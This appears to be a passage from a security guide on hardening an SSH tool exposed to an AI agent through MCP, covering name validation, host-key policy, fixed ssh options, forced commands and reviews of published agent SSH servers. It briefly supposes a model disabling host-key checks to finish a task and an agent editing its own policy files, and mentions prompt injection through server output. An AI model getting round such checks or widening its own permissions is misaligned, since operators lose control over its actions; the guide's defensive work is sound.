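The 10.6 change blocks `$HOME` from getting through as it did in the example above (OpenSSH (2026)). libssh had needed the same fix. In *CVE-2026-59846 Block shell metacharacters from usernames*, Jelen (2026) wrote that libssh's user name filter had not blocked `$` and `\`, which could expose secrets in environment variables. He also moved the blocked characters into a single list so that the host and user name checks would no longer diverge.

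A tool's author can't rely on these checks. They depend on the installed version, and some distributions are slow to add minor fixes. Leadbeater quotes a comment that Red Hat had deferred the 10.1 fix because of its low severity score. The checks also don't apply to names in configuration files, which OpenSSH trusts. This exemption lets people keep unusual names, but the agent must not be able to edit those files. With the 10.6 release, the OpenSSH developers repeated their advice against exposing the `ssh` command line to untrusted input, and added that such mitigations "can not be absolute".

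### Whether OpenSSH should stop using a shell

After the 10.3 release, Demi Marie Obenour asked on a public security mailing list whether it was safe to pass `ssh` an untrusted name that contained only permitted characters. She suggested a pattern for user names and a set of rules for host names, similar to those above. Miller answered "Probably". He could not promise more because OpenSSH has no information about which shell a user has or what the user's configuration does with the name.

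Obenour (2026) then proposed in *Re: Announce: OpenSSH 10.3 released* that `ssh` start these commands directly, with an argument vector. She expected this to fix most injection problems and break only rare configurations.

In his reply of 7 April, Miller (2026) disagreed about how rare they were. He wrote that people "definitely use shell constructs" in `Match exec` and `LocalCommand`, so the change would be a real loss. He added that the SSH server already starts its helper commands directly, but that this is no guarantee either, because an administrator can name a shell as the program and give it the user name as a command.

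In her last message, Obenour (2026) doubted that anyone did that. She asked whether OpenSSH could quote the values correctly if it knew the shell, since most people presumably use a POSIX shell. The thread's index on seclists.org lists no later reply.

It would be hard for `ssh` to quote the user name itself. A careful user may already have written `'%r'`, and if `ssh` added its own single quotes, the first would close the user's quotation and leave the name unprotected. `ssh` would have to parse each command line to determine whether a token was already inside quotes. When OpenBSD's developers introduced the denylist in 2023, they noted that `ssh` has no practical way to determine which quoting rules are in use.

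Miller's argument is convincing for OpenSSH, where a change would break other people's configurations. It is much weaker for a new tool such as `remote_check`, which has no old configurations to support. Its developer can follow Obenour's advice by starting programs directly and leaving out settings that need a shell. If such a setting is unavoidable, the operator knows which shell the account uses and can test the quoting.

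### Checking the address behind a name

A host name such as `status.example.net` can pass every check on its form and still resolve to `127.0.0.1` or a server on the operator's private network, because the owner of a domain can point its names at any address. If the operator's machine runs an SSH server that accepts the tool's key, connecting to a name that resolves to `127.0.0.1` runs the remote command on that machine, outside the sandbox. Claude Code's list of allowed domains doesn't prevent this, because it applies only to sandboxed commands and a local MCP server is not one.

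Refusing all private addresses is the usual advice for tools that fetch web pages. It is often wrong for SSH, because many servers that people manage this way have only private addresses. The operator should list the networks that contain the servers:

```python
import socket

NETWORKS = [ipaddress.ip_network("192.0.2.0/24")]

def resolve(host, port):
    results = socket.getaddrinfo(host, port, type=socket.SOCK_STREAM)
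    addresses = [r[4][0] for r in results]
    for a in addresses:
        if not any(ipaddress.ip_address(a) in n for n in NETWORKS):
            raise ValueError("host is outside the permitted networks")
    return addresses[0]
```

A name can have several addresses, and the function refuses the name if any of them is outside the list. If the tool must reach arbitrary public servers, the author can't list every allowed address and has to exclude special ranges instead. Python's `is_private` property is not enough for that, because it is false for `100.64.0.0/10`, a range that internet providers and some private networks use internally. `is_global` handles that range correctly, but it is true for many multicast addresses, so the tool should refuse those separately.

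The check is useless if the tool then gives `ssh` the name, because `ssh` looks it up again before connecting. Whoever controls the domain could return a permitted address the first time and `127.0.0.1` the second. The tool should pass the address that it checked:

```python
["-o", f"HostKeyAlias={host}", "-p", str(port), "-l", "monitor", "--", address]
```

`HostKeyAlias` makes `ssh` look up the server's key under the original name, so existing entries in `known_hosts` still work. Its value comes from the model, which is acceptable only because `check_host` has already excluded spaces, line breaks and every other character that could change the setting.

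The `ssh` configuration can still redirect the connection. A `Hostname` setting replaces the address on the command line, and a `ProxyCommand` makes its own connection. The author can run the finished command once with `-v` to see which address `ssh` connects to.

A stored destination avoids most of this work. If the table contains numeric addresses, no lookup takes place. If it contains names, the operator can record each server's key in advance, and `ssh` can refuse to connect to a machine without that key. A free-form host often has no recorded key to compare.

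### Test values for the free-form checks

These values are all harmless, even if a check misses them. The results are for the patterns above, with separate parameters for host, user and port. The lookup in `remote_check` would reject every host in the table, because none is an alias.

| Parameter | Value | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| host | `web1.example.com` | accepted, if its address is permitted | all three labels are valid |
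| host | `2001:db8::10` | accepted, if the address is permitted | it is a valid IPv6 address |
| host | `[2001:db8::10]:22` | refused | the port has its own parameter |
| host | `-V` | refused | a label can't begin with a hyphen |
| host | 64 letters, then `.example.com` | refused | the first label is too long |
| host | `127.1` | refused | it is an old form of `127.0.0.1` |
| host | `web1.example.com` and a line break | refused | the whole string must match |
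| host | `root@web1.example.com` | refused | it also sets the user |
| host | `ssh://web1.example.com` | refused | it is an address with a scheme, not a host name |
| host | `wеb1.example.com`, with a Cyrillic `е` | refused | only ASCII letters are allowed |
| host | a valid name that leads to `127.0.0.1` | refused after the lookup | the address is outside the permitted networks |
| user | `$HOME` | refused | a shell could replace it through `%r` |
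| port | `65536` | refused | the highest port is 65535 |
| port | `"22"` | refused | it is text, not a JSON number |

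## Fixing the SSH options and configuration

`destination_args` supplies the port, the user and the address. For all other settings, including which key to use and how to handle unknown servers, `ssh` still reads the configuration files of whoever runs the tool.

### What the tool inherits from the user

Because `ssh` uses the first value it finds and looks at the command line before any file, an option in the argument vector normally overrides the user's choice. It makes this decision separately for each setting, so anything missing from the command line still comes from the files. Suppose the user's `~/.ssh/config` contains this:

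```
Host *
    ForwardAgent yes
    IdentityFile ~/.ssh/id_ed25519
    ControlPath ~/.ssh/sockets/%C

Match exec "/usr/local/bin/on-vpn"
    ProxyJump gateway.example.com
```

The tool's author, who has never seen this file, passes `ForwardAgent=no` and an `IdentityFile` with the tool's own key. The two sources combine like this:

| Setting | What `ssh` does |
|---|---|
| `ForwardAgent` | uses `no`, because the command line comes first |
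| `IdentityFile` | tries the tool's key and then the user's |
| `ControlPath` | uses the user's path, because the tool didn't set one |
| `Match exec` | runs `on-vpn` while reading the file, whatever the tool passed |

Unlike most options, `IdentityFile` accumulates values instead of replacing them, according to OpenBSD's manual. If `web1` rejected the tool's key, `ssh` could therefore log in with the user's personal key, and the check would appear to work normally.

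No command-line option turns off `Match exec`. The short environment in `launch` doesn't help either, because `ssh` ignores `HOME` and gets the home directory from the system's account database.

Some tools inherit the user's SSH configuration on purpose. slepp advertises that existing host aliases, jump hosts, agent forwarding and credentials work without further setup in *ssh-mcp*, which is unrelated to the MCP server of the same name with the flawed description parameter. This is convenient for a developer with thirty servers and two gateways. slepp designed the server for one person on their own machine, and its command tool can already run anything on any host that the configuration reaches, so stricter options would protect little. `remote_check`, however, is supposed to offer only three checks on three hosts, and a single inherited setting can give it more than that.

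### Leaving the user's files out

The `-F` option names a configuration file to use in place of the user's and makes `ssh` ignore the system-wide file. With `-F none`, `ssh` reads no configuration file (OpenBSD). This is the best choice for `remote_check`, because every setting then comes from either the tool's code or the installed version's defaults.

The tool loses the user's aliases and any useful settings in the system-wide file, such as a restriction on ciphers. To recover an alias such as `web1`, the operator can run `ssh -G web1`, which prints its address, port and user, and copy those values into `DESTINATIONS`. If someone changes the port in `~/.ssh/config`, they will have to update `DESTINATIONS` too.

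A jump host needs a dedicated file, because options on the command line generally apply only to the final destination. It could look like this:

```
Host gateway
    Hostname 198.51.100.7
    User jump
    IdentityFile /opt/remote_check/keys/gateway

Host 192.0.2.*
    ProxyJump gateway

Host *
    BatchMode yes
    IdentitiesOnly yes
    StrictHostKeyChecking yes
    UserKnownHostsFile /opt/remote_check/known_hosts
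```

The general settings come last so that they don't override the specific ones. To reach the gateway, `ssh` starts a second copy of itself with the same `-F` value. With `-F none`, that copy would use the default keys and policy for unknown servers.

### Configuration files that a program writes

An operator can write a file this short by hand, but with fifty servers, a script will probably generate it from an inventory. The format has one setting per line, so any inventory value containing a line break can add a setting. If an address in the inventory is `192.0.2.11` followed by a line break and `Compression yes`, the generated file would turn on compression even though the operator never chose it.

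Coder, a product for creating remote development environments, had this flaw in a command that edits the user's SSH configuration (GHSA-mcqq-fqgf-rxwm). According to MITRE's *Coder vulnerable to SSH config injection via unsanitized server-supplied values* (2026), `coder config-ssh` copied two values, `HostnameSuffix` and `SSHConfigOptions`, from the Coder server into `~/.ssh/config` without checking them for line breaks or restricting which settings they could add. An injected `ProxyCommand` would run on the developer's workstation, and PT Security's *PT-2026-56071 · Coder · Coder* notes that it would apply to every SSH connection, not only those to Coder.

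To exploit the flaw, an attacker had to run or compromise a server, intercept traffic between the server and the user, or have administrator access to the two settings. The flaw still scores 8.3 out of 10 because one server could reach the workstations of everyone who ran the command.

Coder's developers now check both values against a strict set of characters that excludes line breaks. GitLab's *CVE-2026-55427* (2026) lists the repaired versions as 2.29.17, 2.32.7, 2.33.8 and 2.34.2. The text of MITRE's record misprints the first as 2.29.7. Neither record mentions a limit on which options the server may set through `SSHConfigOptions`, so users of a repaired version probably still have to trust the server's administrators.

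People who couldn't upgrade were advised to read the output of `coder config-ssh --dry-run` before applying it. A script that writes a configuration for `remote_check` should offer the same preview and run every host, user and port through the checks for free-form values. `ssh` will not reject a bad jump host in the configuration file, because OpenSSH treats the names in such files as trusted.

### Checking which server answered

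Every SSH server has a host key, which `ssh` compares with the key it has stored for that server. `StrictHostKeyChecking` determines what happens when there is no stored key or the two differ:

| Value | No stored key | Different key |
|---|---|---|
| `yes` | refuses | refuses |
| `accept-new` | stores the key and connects | refuses |
| `ask` (the default) | asks the user, or refuses if prompts are off | refuses |
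| `no` | stores the key and connects | connects, with some restrictions |

If the tool connects to an impostor server, logging in with a key limits the damage, because the impostor never receives the private key and can't reuse the login on the real server. The impostor still receives the remote command and controls the output. A person might notice odd disk figures, but a model will read whatever comes back, which could be a false report or a prompt injection.

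The right value for `remote_check` is `yes`, which requires the operator to record each server's key in advance and again whenever someone rebuilds the server. `ssh-keyscan` fetches a key over the network, so the operator should compare its fingerprint with the one that `ssh-keygen -l -f /etc/ssh/ssh_host_ed25519_key` prints on the server's own console. For test machines that exist for an hour, a build system can sign each new host key with a certificate authority, and one line in the tool's `known_hosts` file then covers all of them.

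`accept-new` leaves only the first connection to a host unprotected, which is a reasonable compromise when the stored keys last for years and most connections go to familiar machines. It does much less for a tool that runs in a fresh container each time, because every connection is then a first connection and `ssh` accepts whatever key the host presents. `ssh` also accepts any key from a free-form host with no recorded key.

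With `StrictHostKeyChecking=no`, `ssh` turns off password logins if the host's key has changed, so that an impostor can't collect the password. This doesn't help a tool that logs in with a private key.

Three more settings complete the policy. `UserKnownHostsFile` names the file that holds the recorded keys, and `GlobalKnownHostsFile=/dev/null` prevents `ssh` from also trusting keys in the system-wide file. `UpdateHostKeys=no` stops a server from adding further keys after a login, so the operator has to record the new key by hand when a key change is planned.

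### How published tools treat host keys

Strands Agents, an open-source toolkit from Amazon Web Services for building agents, includes `SshSandbox`, which runs an agent's commands on a remote machine. Unlike `remote_check`, it lets the agent run any command there, but it has to protect the local machine in the same way. It always sets `BatchMode`, which turns off prompts, and it uses `accept-new` unless the developer chooses otherwise.

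`SshSandbox` also accepts extra SSH options, but only from an allowlist of settings for connection tuning, cryptography and authentication. Any other option raises an error when the developer's program creates the sandbox, before it opens any connection. The allowlist is meant to stop options supplied by a model or a user from running local commands through `ProxyCommand` or `LocalCommand`.

Two switches turn these protections off. `allow_unsafe_ssh_options` lets every option through, and the guide warns developers never to combine it with untrusted input. `allow_unknown_hosts` has a misleading name, because `SshSandbox` already connects to unknown hosts by default. According to Strands Agents' *strands.sandbox.ssh*, the switch sets `StrictHostKeyChecking=no`, so a developer who turns it on to reach a new server also makes `SshSandbox` accept any known host whose key has changed.

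The allowlist covers only the options the developer passes. The Strands documentation doesn't mention `-F`, so a `ProxyCommand` in the user's own configuration would presumably still run.

skot, in *mcp-ssh-tool*, documents a looser default. This MCP server doesn't enforce host key checks unless the operator sets `STRICT_HOST_KEY_CHECKING=true`. It also accepts passwords as tool arguments and tries a password before any key. An impostor could therefore collect the password at the first login, which a key login would have prevented. The relaxed default saves a new user one error message, and that seems a poor trade for a tool that can also run commands with `sudo`.

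The *SSH backend* of OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, shows that strict host key checking is practical as a default. The operator can change this setting, and can either specify the key and `known_hosts` files or supply their contents from a secret store. If the contents come from a secret store, OpenClaw writes them to temporary files that only its own account can read, and deletes the files when the session ends.

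The host key checking policy belongs in the tool's fixed options. In slepp's server, the model can choose the policy, because `strict_host_key_checking` is a tool parameter that accepts `no`. slepp describes SSH's keys and `known_hosts` as the security boundary. A model that gets a "host key has changed" error could remove the `known_hosts` half of that boundary just to finish its task, even if no attacker asked it to.

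### One key and no prompts

`BatchMode=yes` disables password prompts and requests to confirm a host key. Without it, a password prompt on the terminal could keep the tool waiting until its time limit. The drawback is that `ssh` can't ask for a key's passphrase either.

The tool should have its own key for each server, or at least a key it doesn't share with the user. The operator can then revoke that key without locking anyone out. The operator can also attach a forced command to the key on the server, so that the server runs that command whatever the client requests.

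By default, `ssh` offers the server every key in `ssh-agent` as well as those in files. `IdentitiesOnly=yes` limits it to the keys listed in the configuration, and `IdentityAgent=none` stops it from using `ssh-agent`. Neither option removes any extra `IdentityFile` in the user's configuration, which is another reason to use `-F none`.

The short option `-i` also selects a key, but it is less safe than `-o IdentityFile=`. If the key file is missing, the login fails with `-o IdentityFile=`, but with `-i`, `ssh` prints a warning and tries the default keys in `~/.ssh`. A mistyped path after `-i` could therefore log the tool in as someone with far more access.

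The key file has to be unencrypted because nobody is present to type a passphrase, so anyone who can read the file can use the key. The operator should keep both sandboxed commands and the agent's built-in Read tool out of `/opt/remote_check/keys`. Alternatively, `ssh-agent` can hold the private key. The author then sets `IdentityAgent` to the path of the `ssh-agent` socket and `IdentityFile` to the public key, so that `ssh` uses the matching private key. Someone has to load the key again each time `ssh-agent` restarts.

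### Local commands and forwarding

`ProxyCommand=none` prevents `ssh` from starting a local program to make the connection. It also blocks `ProxyJump`, since `ssh` uses whichever of the two it finds first and ignores the other. A developer who later adds a jump host through a configuration file has to remove this option, which at least makes the change visible in the code.

`PermitLocalCommand=no` makes `ssh` ignore `LocalCommand`, but the manual describes other ways to run local code. `KnownHostsCommand` names a program that `ssh` runs to get host keys, and `PKCS11Provider` names a library that it loads to use a hardware key. slepp's server accepts extra SSH arguments from the model and rejects those on a list of dangerous ones, but the documented list doesn't include `KnownHostsCommand`. The allowlist in `SshSandbox` excludes such settings even if its developers never thought of them, and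 `remote_check` accepts no extra options at all.

Agent forwarding lets programs on the server use the keys in the user's local `ssh-agent`. Anyone with root access to the server can't copy the keys but can use them to log in elsewhere while the connection lasts. `ForwardAgent=no` disables agent forwarding. `ClearAllForwardings=yes` disables port forwarding, which could otherwise open a route between the server and the operator's network in either direction. None of the three checks needs either feature.

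### Connection sharing

`ssh` can send several sessions through one connection, which avoids a new login for each session. `ControlPath` names the socket that the sessions use to share the connection. If the user already has a shared connection to `web1` with the same account, the tool's session can join it. The user logged in with a personal key, so the tool's own key and any forced command attached to it would not apply, and `ssh` would not check the host key again.

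`ControlPath=none` forces a new connection for every call. Another reason to keep sessions apart is an attack described in OpenSSH's notes for version 10.6. Fabian Bäumer and Marcus Brinkmann found that sessions on a compressed connection share a compression dictionary, so someone who can influence one session's traffic can recover secrets from another. OpenSSH responded by making its compression less effective.

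Without connection sharing, each command starts more slowly because it needs its own login. slepp recommends sharing for agents that run many quick commands on the same host, but the extra login hardly matters for a disk check every few minutes.

### Terminals and timeouts

With the `-T` option, `ssh` does not request a terminal on the server. Without a terminal, the server keeps normal output separate from error messages, and programs usually leave out colour codes that would clutter the model's input. Commands that need a terminal, such as `top` or a `sudo` that asks for a password, will fail, but no fixed check should depend on them.

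`ConnectTimeout=5` limits the time for reaching the server and agreeing on encryption, but not for the login or the remote command. Two other options detect a connection that dies later. `ServerAliveInterval=5` makes `ssh` send a message after five seconds without data, and `ServerAliveCountMax=2` makes it disconnect after two unanswered messages, or about ten seconds. A server can answer these messages while the command hangs, so the 20-second limit in `launch` is still necessary.

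The shorter limits mainly produce more useful errors. When `ssh` times out on its own, it exits with status 255 and an error message, so the tool can report to the model that the server didn't answer. If the remote command fails, `ssh` normally returns that command's status instead. A slow link may need longer limits, which the author can find by timing a few real connections.

### The finished vector

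With a `key` field added to `Destination`, the whole vector looks like this:

```python
SSH_OPTIONS = [
    "-F", "none",
    "-T",
    "-o", "BatchMode=yes",
    "-o", "StrictHostKeyChecking=yes",
    "-o", "UserKnownHostsFile=/opt/remote_check/known_hosts",
    "-o", "GlobalKnownHostsFile=/dev/null",
    "-o", "UpdateHostKeys=no",
    "-o", "IdentitiesOnly=yes",
    "-o", "IdentityAgent=none",
    "-o", "ProxyCommand=none",
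    "-o", "PermitLocalCommand=no",
    "-o", "ForwardAgent=no",
    "-o", "ClearAllForwardings=yes",
    "-o", "ControlPath=none",
    "-o", "ConnectTimeout=5",
    "-o", "ServerAliveInterval=5",
    "-o", "ServerAliveCountMax=2",
]

def ssh_args(alias, remote_command):
    d = DESTINATIONS[alias]
    return [
        SSH, *SSH_OPTIONS,
        "-o", f"IdentityFile={d.key}",
        "-o", f"HostKeyAlias={alias}",
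        "-p", str(d.port),
        "-l", d.user,
        "--", d.address, remote_command,
    ]
```

`launch` now passes this list to `subprocess.run` instead of the shorter one. `HostKeyAlias` lets each line of the `known_hosts` file begin with `web1`, `web2` or `web3` instead of an address.

Seven of the fixed options only repeat what `ssh` does without a configuration file: `-T`, `UpdateHostKeys`, `ProxyCommand`, `PermitLocalCommand`, `ForwardAgent`, `ClearAllForwardings` and `ControlPath`. They are worth keeping because someone may later replace `none` with a real file, which may contain settings they don't expect.

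### Confirming the settings with `ssh -G`

With `-G`, `ssh` works out its settings, prints them and exits without connecting. The test should use the tool's own vector, because a command that someone retypes by hand may differ from it:

```python
def effective_settings(alias):
    args = ssh_args(alias, "true")
    args.insert(1, "-G")
    return subprocess.run(
        args, env=ENV, cwd="/", stdin=subprocess.DEVNULL,
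        capture_output=True, encoding="utf-8", check=True, timeout=5,
    ).stdout
```

For `web1`, the output should include these lines among many others:

```
user monitor
hostname 192.0.2.11
port 22
batchmode yes
forwardagent no
identitiesonly yes
permitlocalcommand no
stricthostkeychecking true
updatehostkeys false
hostkeyalias web1
identityagent none
identityfile /opt/remote_check/keys/web1
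userknownhostsfile /opt/remote_check/known_hosts
```

`ssh` prints some values differently from how they were set, such as `true` for `StrictHostKeyChecking=yes`. The output should have exactly one `identityfile` line. It should have no `proxycommand`, `proxyjump` or `controlpath` line, since `ssh` leaves out settings that are off.

To confirm that `-F none` works, the author can add the harmless line `Compression yes` at the top of `~/.ssh/config` and run the function again. The output should still contain `compression no`. If it contains `compression yes` instead, `ssh` is reading the file that the tool was supposed to exclude.

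Simplified Guide recommends running `ssh -G` as the same account that will make the connection, because another account can have a different configuration. The command should also be run on every kind of system where the operator installs the tool, because distributions change OpenSSH. Debian's version sets `ServerAliveInterval` to 300 seconds when `BatchMode` is on, which is far too long for a tool with a 20-second limit. openSUSE's manual adds a fourth configuration source to the three in OpenBSD's, a vendor file in `/usr/etc/ssh`.

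`ssh -G` evaluates `Match` blocks, so if it reads a configuration file with `Match exec`, it runs the command given there. A tool should therefore never use `ssh -G` with the user's configuration to test a host name that came from the model.

The author can save the output for each of the three hosts alongside the tool's code and compare it with new output after every OpenSSH upgrade. A changed default will show up as a changed line.

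## Controlling what the remote machine runs and which files move

The last element of the vector that `ssh_args` builds is `remote_command`. No shell on the operator's machine parses it, but a shell on the server does, so a value inside it can still run as a command there. Tools that copy files have a further problem, because the server supplies some of the file names.

### What the remote shell receives

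`ssh` joins the arguments of a remote command into one line, which the account's login shell parses on the server. Wang (2023), in *command [argument ...] in ssh(1)*, called this a "footgun", because people expect a program that accepts separate arguments to keep them separate. Stuge (2023) replied that the protocol causes this, not the shells.

Suppose a tool runs `df` on the server with a file name from the model. Two harmless names show what happens on each machine:

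| Stage | Name `a b` | Name `a;b` |
|---|---|---|
| The tool's argument list | `"df"`, `"a b"` | `"df"`, `"a;b"` |
| What the local `ssh` receives | the same two strings | the same two strings |
| What `ssh` sends | `df a b` | `df a;b` |
| What the remote shell does | runs `df` on two files, `a` and `b` | runs `df` on `a`, then looks for a program named `b` |

A space can also turn part of a value into an option. The Wooledge wiki's *ssh eats my word boundaries!* gives the example `make CFLAGS="-g -O"`, which is two words locally but three on the server, so `-O` becomes a separate argument. A value such as `a -V` would therefore pass a check for a leading hyphen and still give the remote program an option.

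### Templates, quoting and structured input

The simplest fix is to fill a fixed command template with values from closed sets. For `tail_log`, the tool could send `tail -n 200 /var/log/nginx/access.log`, where the number is a checked integer and the path comes from a table. The remote shell still parses the line, but the tool's author can read every possible command in advance. This works only if each parameter has few enough values to list.

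For such a parameter, the tool can quote the value for the remote shell. Python's `shlex.join(["df", "--", path])` produces a line that a POSIX shell splits back into the original three strings. The `--` keeps `df` from reading the path as an option, which quoting does not prevent.

`ssh` cannot do this quoting itself. When someone proposed an option to quote each argument, Marian replied in *Proposal* that the client doesn't know the account's login shell and that some servers aren't Unix-like. Marian preferred adding a new type of request that starts a program directly, without a shell.

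An operator of a few servers knows which shell each one uses, so quoting can work, but it can fail if someone later changes the account's shell. For example, `shlex.quote` turns the harmless name `a\` into `'a\'`, which fish treats as an unfinished string because it reads `\'` as a literal quote. On a Windows server whose shell is `cmd.exe`, single quotes don't quote anything.

With a small program installed on the server, the tool doesn't need to quote values for the remote shell. The tool always sends the same command, such as `/usr/local/lib/remote_check/run`, and passes the values as JSON on the program's standard input. The remote shell parses only the constant command, and the program reads the values as data, whatever characters they contain. The program must then check the values and start other programs with an argument vector. The operator has to install and update the program on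 every server, which is hard to justify for a single `df` but reasonable for a tool with several checks.

None of these repairs restricts the key. Anyone who obtains it can ignore the tool and send the server a command of their own.

### A forced command for `remote_check`

On the server, the `authorized_keys` file lists the public keys that may log in to an account. The option `command="..."` at the start of a key's entry sets a forced command. According to OpenSSH's *sshd(8)*, the server runs this command instead of whatever the client requested, even an interactive shell or a file transfer, and stores the client's original command in the environment variable `SSH_ORIGINAL_COMMAND`.

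For `remote_check`, the `monitor` account on each server needs this entry, on one line:

```
restrict,command="/usr/local/lib/remote_check/dispatch" ssh-ed25519 PUBLIC_KEY remote_check
```

`restrict` turns off port, agent and X11 forwarding, terminals, and the account's `~/.ssh/rc` startup script. Without it, a client could ignore the forced command and use the connection to reach other machines on the server's network. If the operator's machine has a fixed address, a `from="..."` option also makes a stolen key harder to use.

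A key can have only one forced command, as answers on Server Fault point out. If the tool offered only `disk_usage`, the entry could name `df -h` directly and the server would need no other code. Three checks with parameters need either several keys or a dispatcher, which is a program that reads the request and decides what to run. `authprogs`, which Debian packages, is a general dispatcher that compares each request with a configuration file. One for `remote_check` is short enough to write by hand:

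```python
#!/usr/bin/python3 -I
import os
import re
import sys

LOGS = {
    "nginx": "/var/log/nginx/access.log",
    "app": "/var/log/app/app.log",
    "worker": "/var/log/app/worker.log",
    "cron": "/var/log/cron.log",
}

def argv_for(request):
    words = request.split(" ")
    if words == ["disk_usage"]:
        return ["/bin/df", "-h"]
    if len(words) == 2 and words[0] == "service_status" and words[1] in LOGS:
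        return ["/bin/systemctl", "is-active", words[1]]
    if len(words) == 3 and words[0] == "tail_log" and words[1] in LOGS:
        if re.fullmatch(r"[1-9][0-9]{0,2}", words[2]) and int(words[2]) <= 500:
            return ["/usr/bin/tail", "-n", words[2], LOGS[words[1]]]
    sys.exit("request refused")

argv = argv_for(os.environ.get("SSH_ORIGINAL_COMMAND", ""))
os.execve(argv[0], argv, {"PATH": "/usr/bin:/bin", "LC_ALL": "C"})
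```

On the operator's machine, the tool builds the request from arguments that `validate` has accepted:

```python
def request_for(args):
    words = [args["check"]]
    if "service" in args:
        words.append(args["service"])
    if "lines" in args:
        words.append(str(args["lines"]))
    return " ".join(words)
```

A call for 200 lines of the nginx log sends `tail_log nginx 200`. If the operator forgets to set the forced command on one server, the login shell there looks for a program called `tail_log` and doesn't find one, so the check fails and reveals the mistake. If the tool sent a complete `tail` command instead, it would appear to work, and nobody would notice that its key could run any command.

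The dispatcher must never pass the request back to a shell, for example with `eval`. In the comments on a 2013 Kudelski Security post, a reader who believed `cd ~/$SSH_ORIGINAL_COMMAND && git pull` was open to injection even with quotation marks asked how to protect it. The reply was that quoting the variable is enough, because the shell doesn't parse a variable's contents as commands. A semicolon in the value therefore can't start a new command, but a quoted `../` can still lead to another directory. The reply's example prevents both by also comparing the whole value with two permitted folder names.

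Some details of the account matter too:

- The server runs even a forced command through the login shell, so setting the account's shell to `nologin` makes every check fail.
- Root should own the dispatcher, `authorized_keys` and the directories that contain them. Otherwise a flaw in one check could let an attacker rewrite the rules.
- The forced command applies to one key. If `monitor` also has a password or a second key, a `ForceCommand` in the server's own configuration covers every login to the account.

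#### Tunnel forwarding and `restrict`

SSH can also carry a network tunnel, which passes whole network packets between the two machines. The `restrict` keyword should have blocked tunnels but did not do so reliably until October 2026. Version 10.5 corrected one flaw (OpenSSH, 2026), which Coopersmith (2026) lists as CVE-2026-73283. According to OpenSSH's notes for version 10.6, the server now fully honours `restrict`, after a separate problem with the keyword. Before version 10.4, the broader setting `DisableForwarding=yes` also failed to override `PermitTunnel=yes`, contrary to the manual (OpenSSH, 2026).

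Servers refuse tunnels unless an administrator turns on `PermitTunnel`, so few servers were exposed. An operator can check with `sshd -G -C user=monitor`, which prints the settings that apply to the `monitor` account. The output should contain `PermitTunnel no`, or `permittunnel no` on older versions.

### Why the server checks again

The dispatcher repeats the checks in `validate` because the server can verify that the client holds the key, but not that `remote_check` built the string it receives. A process that can read the key file can start `ssh` itself, but the dispatcher limits it to the 2,005 requests that each server permits. The SSH standard (Ylonen and Lonvick) also makes this the server's job by requiring "normal precautions" against unauthorized commands, though it doesn't specify any.

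Writing the two checks separately is better than copying one function to both machines, since a mistake in a shared function would affect both. However, the lists can stop matching. If someone adds a service to the tool but not to the server, the server refuses it, which is inconvenient but safe.

A dispatcher can also have flaws. `rrsync`, a script that comes with the file-copying program rsync, is meant to confine a key to one directory when used as a forced command. In August 2026, the rsync project fixed a flaw that let a client escape that directory (CVE-2026-53783). Debian attributes the flaw to an unsafe option allowlist and to a delay between checking a path and using it, during which the path could change. `remote_check` takes neither options nor paths from the client, so its dispatcher has neither problem.

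### Whether a remote command can be a prepared statement

agentic_ssh is an MCP server that lets agents run commands on the hosts in a user's SSH configuration. The operator can define extra tools as templates, which the documentation calls "SQL-Style Prepared Statements". One example, `git_pull`, updates a Git repository. Its template is a list of strings that fixes the program, the directory and the remote repository, and ends with the placeholder `{{branch}}`. The model supplies the branch name, which must pass a validation rule called `strict`.

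A database parses a prepared statement while its values are still placeholders. The application supplies the values separately, so they can't change the structure of the parsed query. SSH has no such separation, so agentic_ssh must put the value into the command string before sending it, and the remote shell parses the two together. According to the 0.2.6 documentation, the tool escapes the parameters and executes the command "directly", but the page for a later version, 0.3.5, describes templates that agentic_ssh escapes and joins. This is quoting, so it depends on the remote shell in the same way.

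The template is still much better than a free-form command, because it fixes the program and the number of arguments. The validation rules add protection that doesn't depend on the shell. The `strict` rule allows only letters, digits and hyphens, none of which can end a command. By that description, though, it would also accept `--dry-run` as a branch name, which `git pull` would parse as an option. The template should have `--end-of-options` before `{{branch}}`, if the server's version of Git supports it there.

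The `path` rule permits dots and slashes, so it does not keep a value inside a directory. The `permissive` rule skips the character checks. Three tools in the sample configuration combine `permissive` with `allow_shell = true`, which lets the operator write the template as a shell command. One of them contains `systemctl status {{args}}`, with no quotation marks around `{{args}}`. The documentation describes escaping only for templates written as lists, so an operator who copies this example should assume that a semicolon in `args` ends the command.

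agentic_ssh also has a `run_command` tool that accepts any command. The documented settings limit which hosts it can reach but include no switch to turn it off. Unless the operator blocks it in the agent's permission rules, the model can bypass every template. A constant command that reads JSON is closer to a prepared statement, because the shell has finished parsing before the program reads any values.

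### Tools that accept any remote command

Some servers let the model write the whole command and then filter it. MCP SSH Orchestrator's *Tools Reference* describes a `command` parameter of up to 10,000 characters. The server rejects null bytes and control characters, except tabs, carriage returns and line breaks. This keeps some malformed input out of logs and terminals but does little against injection, because it still allows dollar signs, backticks, and the semicolons and line breaks that separate commands.

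The main control is a policy that the operator writes. In the documented examples, a rule called `prod-readonly` allows `uptime`, and another call fails because it contains blocked text. Blocking text is weak because a shell accepts the same command written in many ways. A rule against `uptime -p` would not match the command with two spaces or with quotation marks around `-p`. Allowing only a few exact commands is much stronger, but an operator who does this has written most of a structured tool.

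MCP SSH Orchestrator has features worth copying. Its `ssh_plan` tool reports what the policy would decide without running the command, and the sample host has limits of 30 seconds and 512 KiB of output. It identifies hosts by alias, so the model can't supply an address. But another tool reloads the policy files, so an agent that can edit those files could change its own permissions during a session.

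Such a server suits an administrator who reads each command before approving it. If an agent works unattended, an account on the server with few permissions would give more protection than the filter.

### Choosing between scp, sftp and rsync

`remote_check` returns text and moves no files, but users may soon ask for a report or a configuration file. OpenSSH includes `scp` and `sftp` for copying files, and many administrators prefer rsync because it transfers only what has changed.

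| Program | Whether a remote shell reads the file name | Symbolic links in a recursive copy |
|---|---|---|
| `scp` | only with `-O`, which selects the old protocol | follows them and copies the files they point to |
| `sftp` | no | does not follow them |
| `rsync` | yes by default, but not with `-s` | copies them as links with `-a` |

`scp` stopped sending file names through the remote shell in version 9.0, when it switched to the SFTP protocol. OpenBSD's *scp* manual page warns that the `-O` option, which selects the old protocol, makes careful quoting necessary again. `scp` also treats a local name containing a colon as a remote host, so `notes:1.txt` could make it connect to a machine called `notes`. A full path such as `/srv/outbox/notes:1.txt` prevents this.

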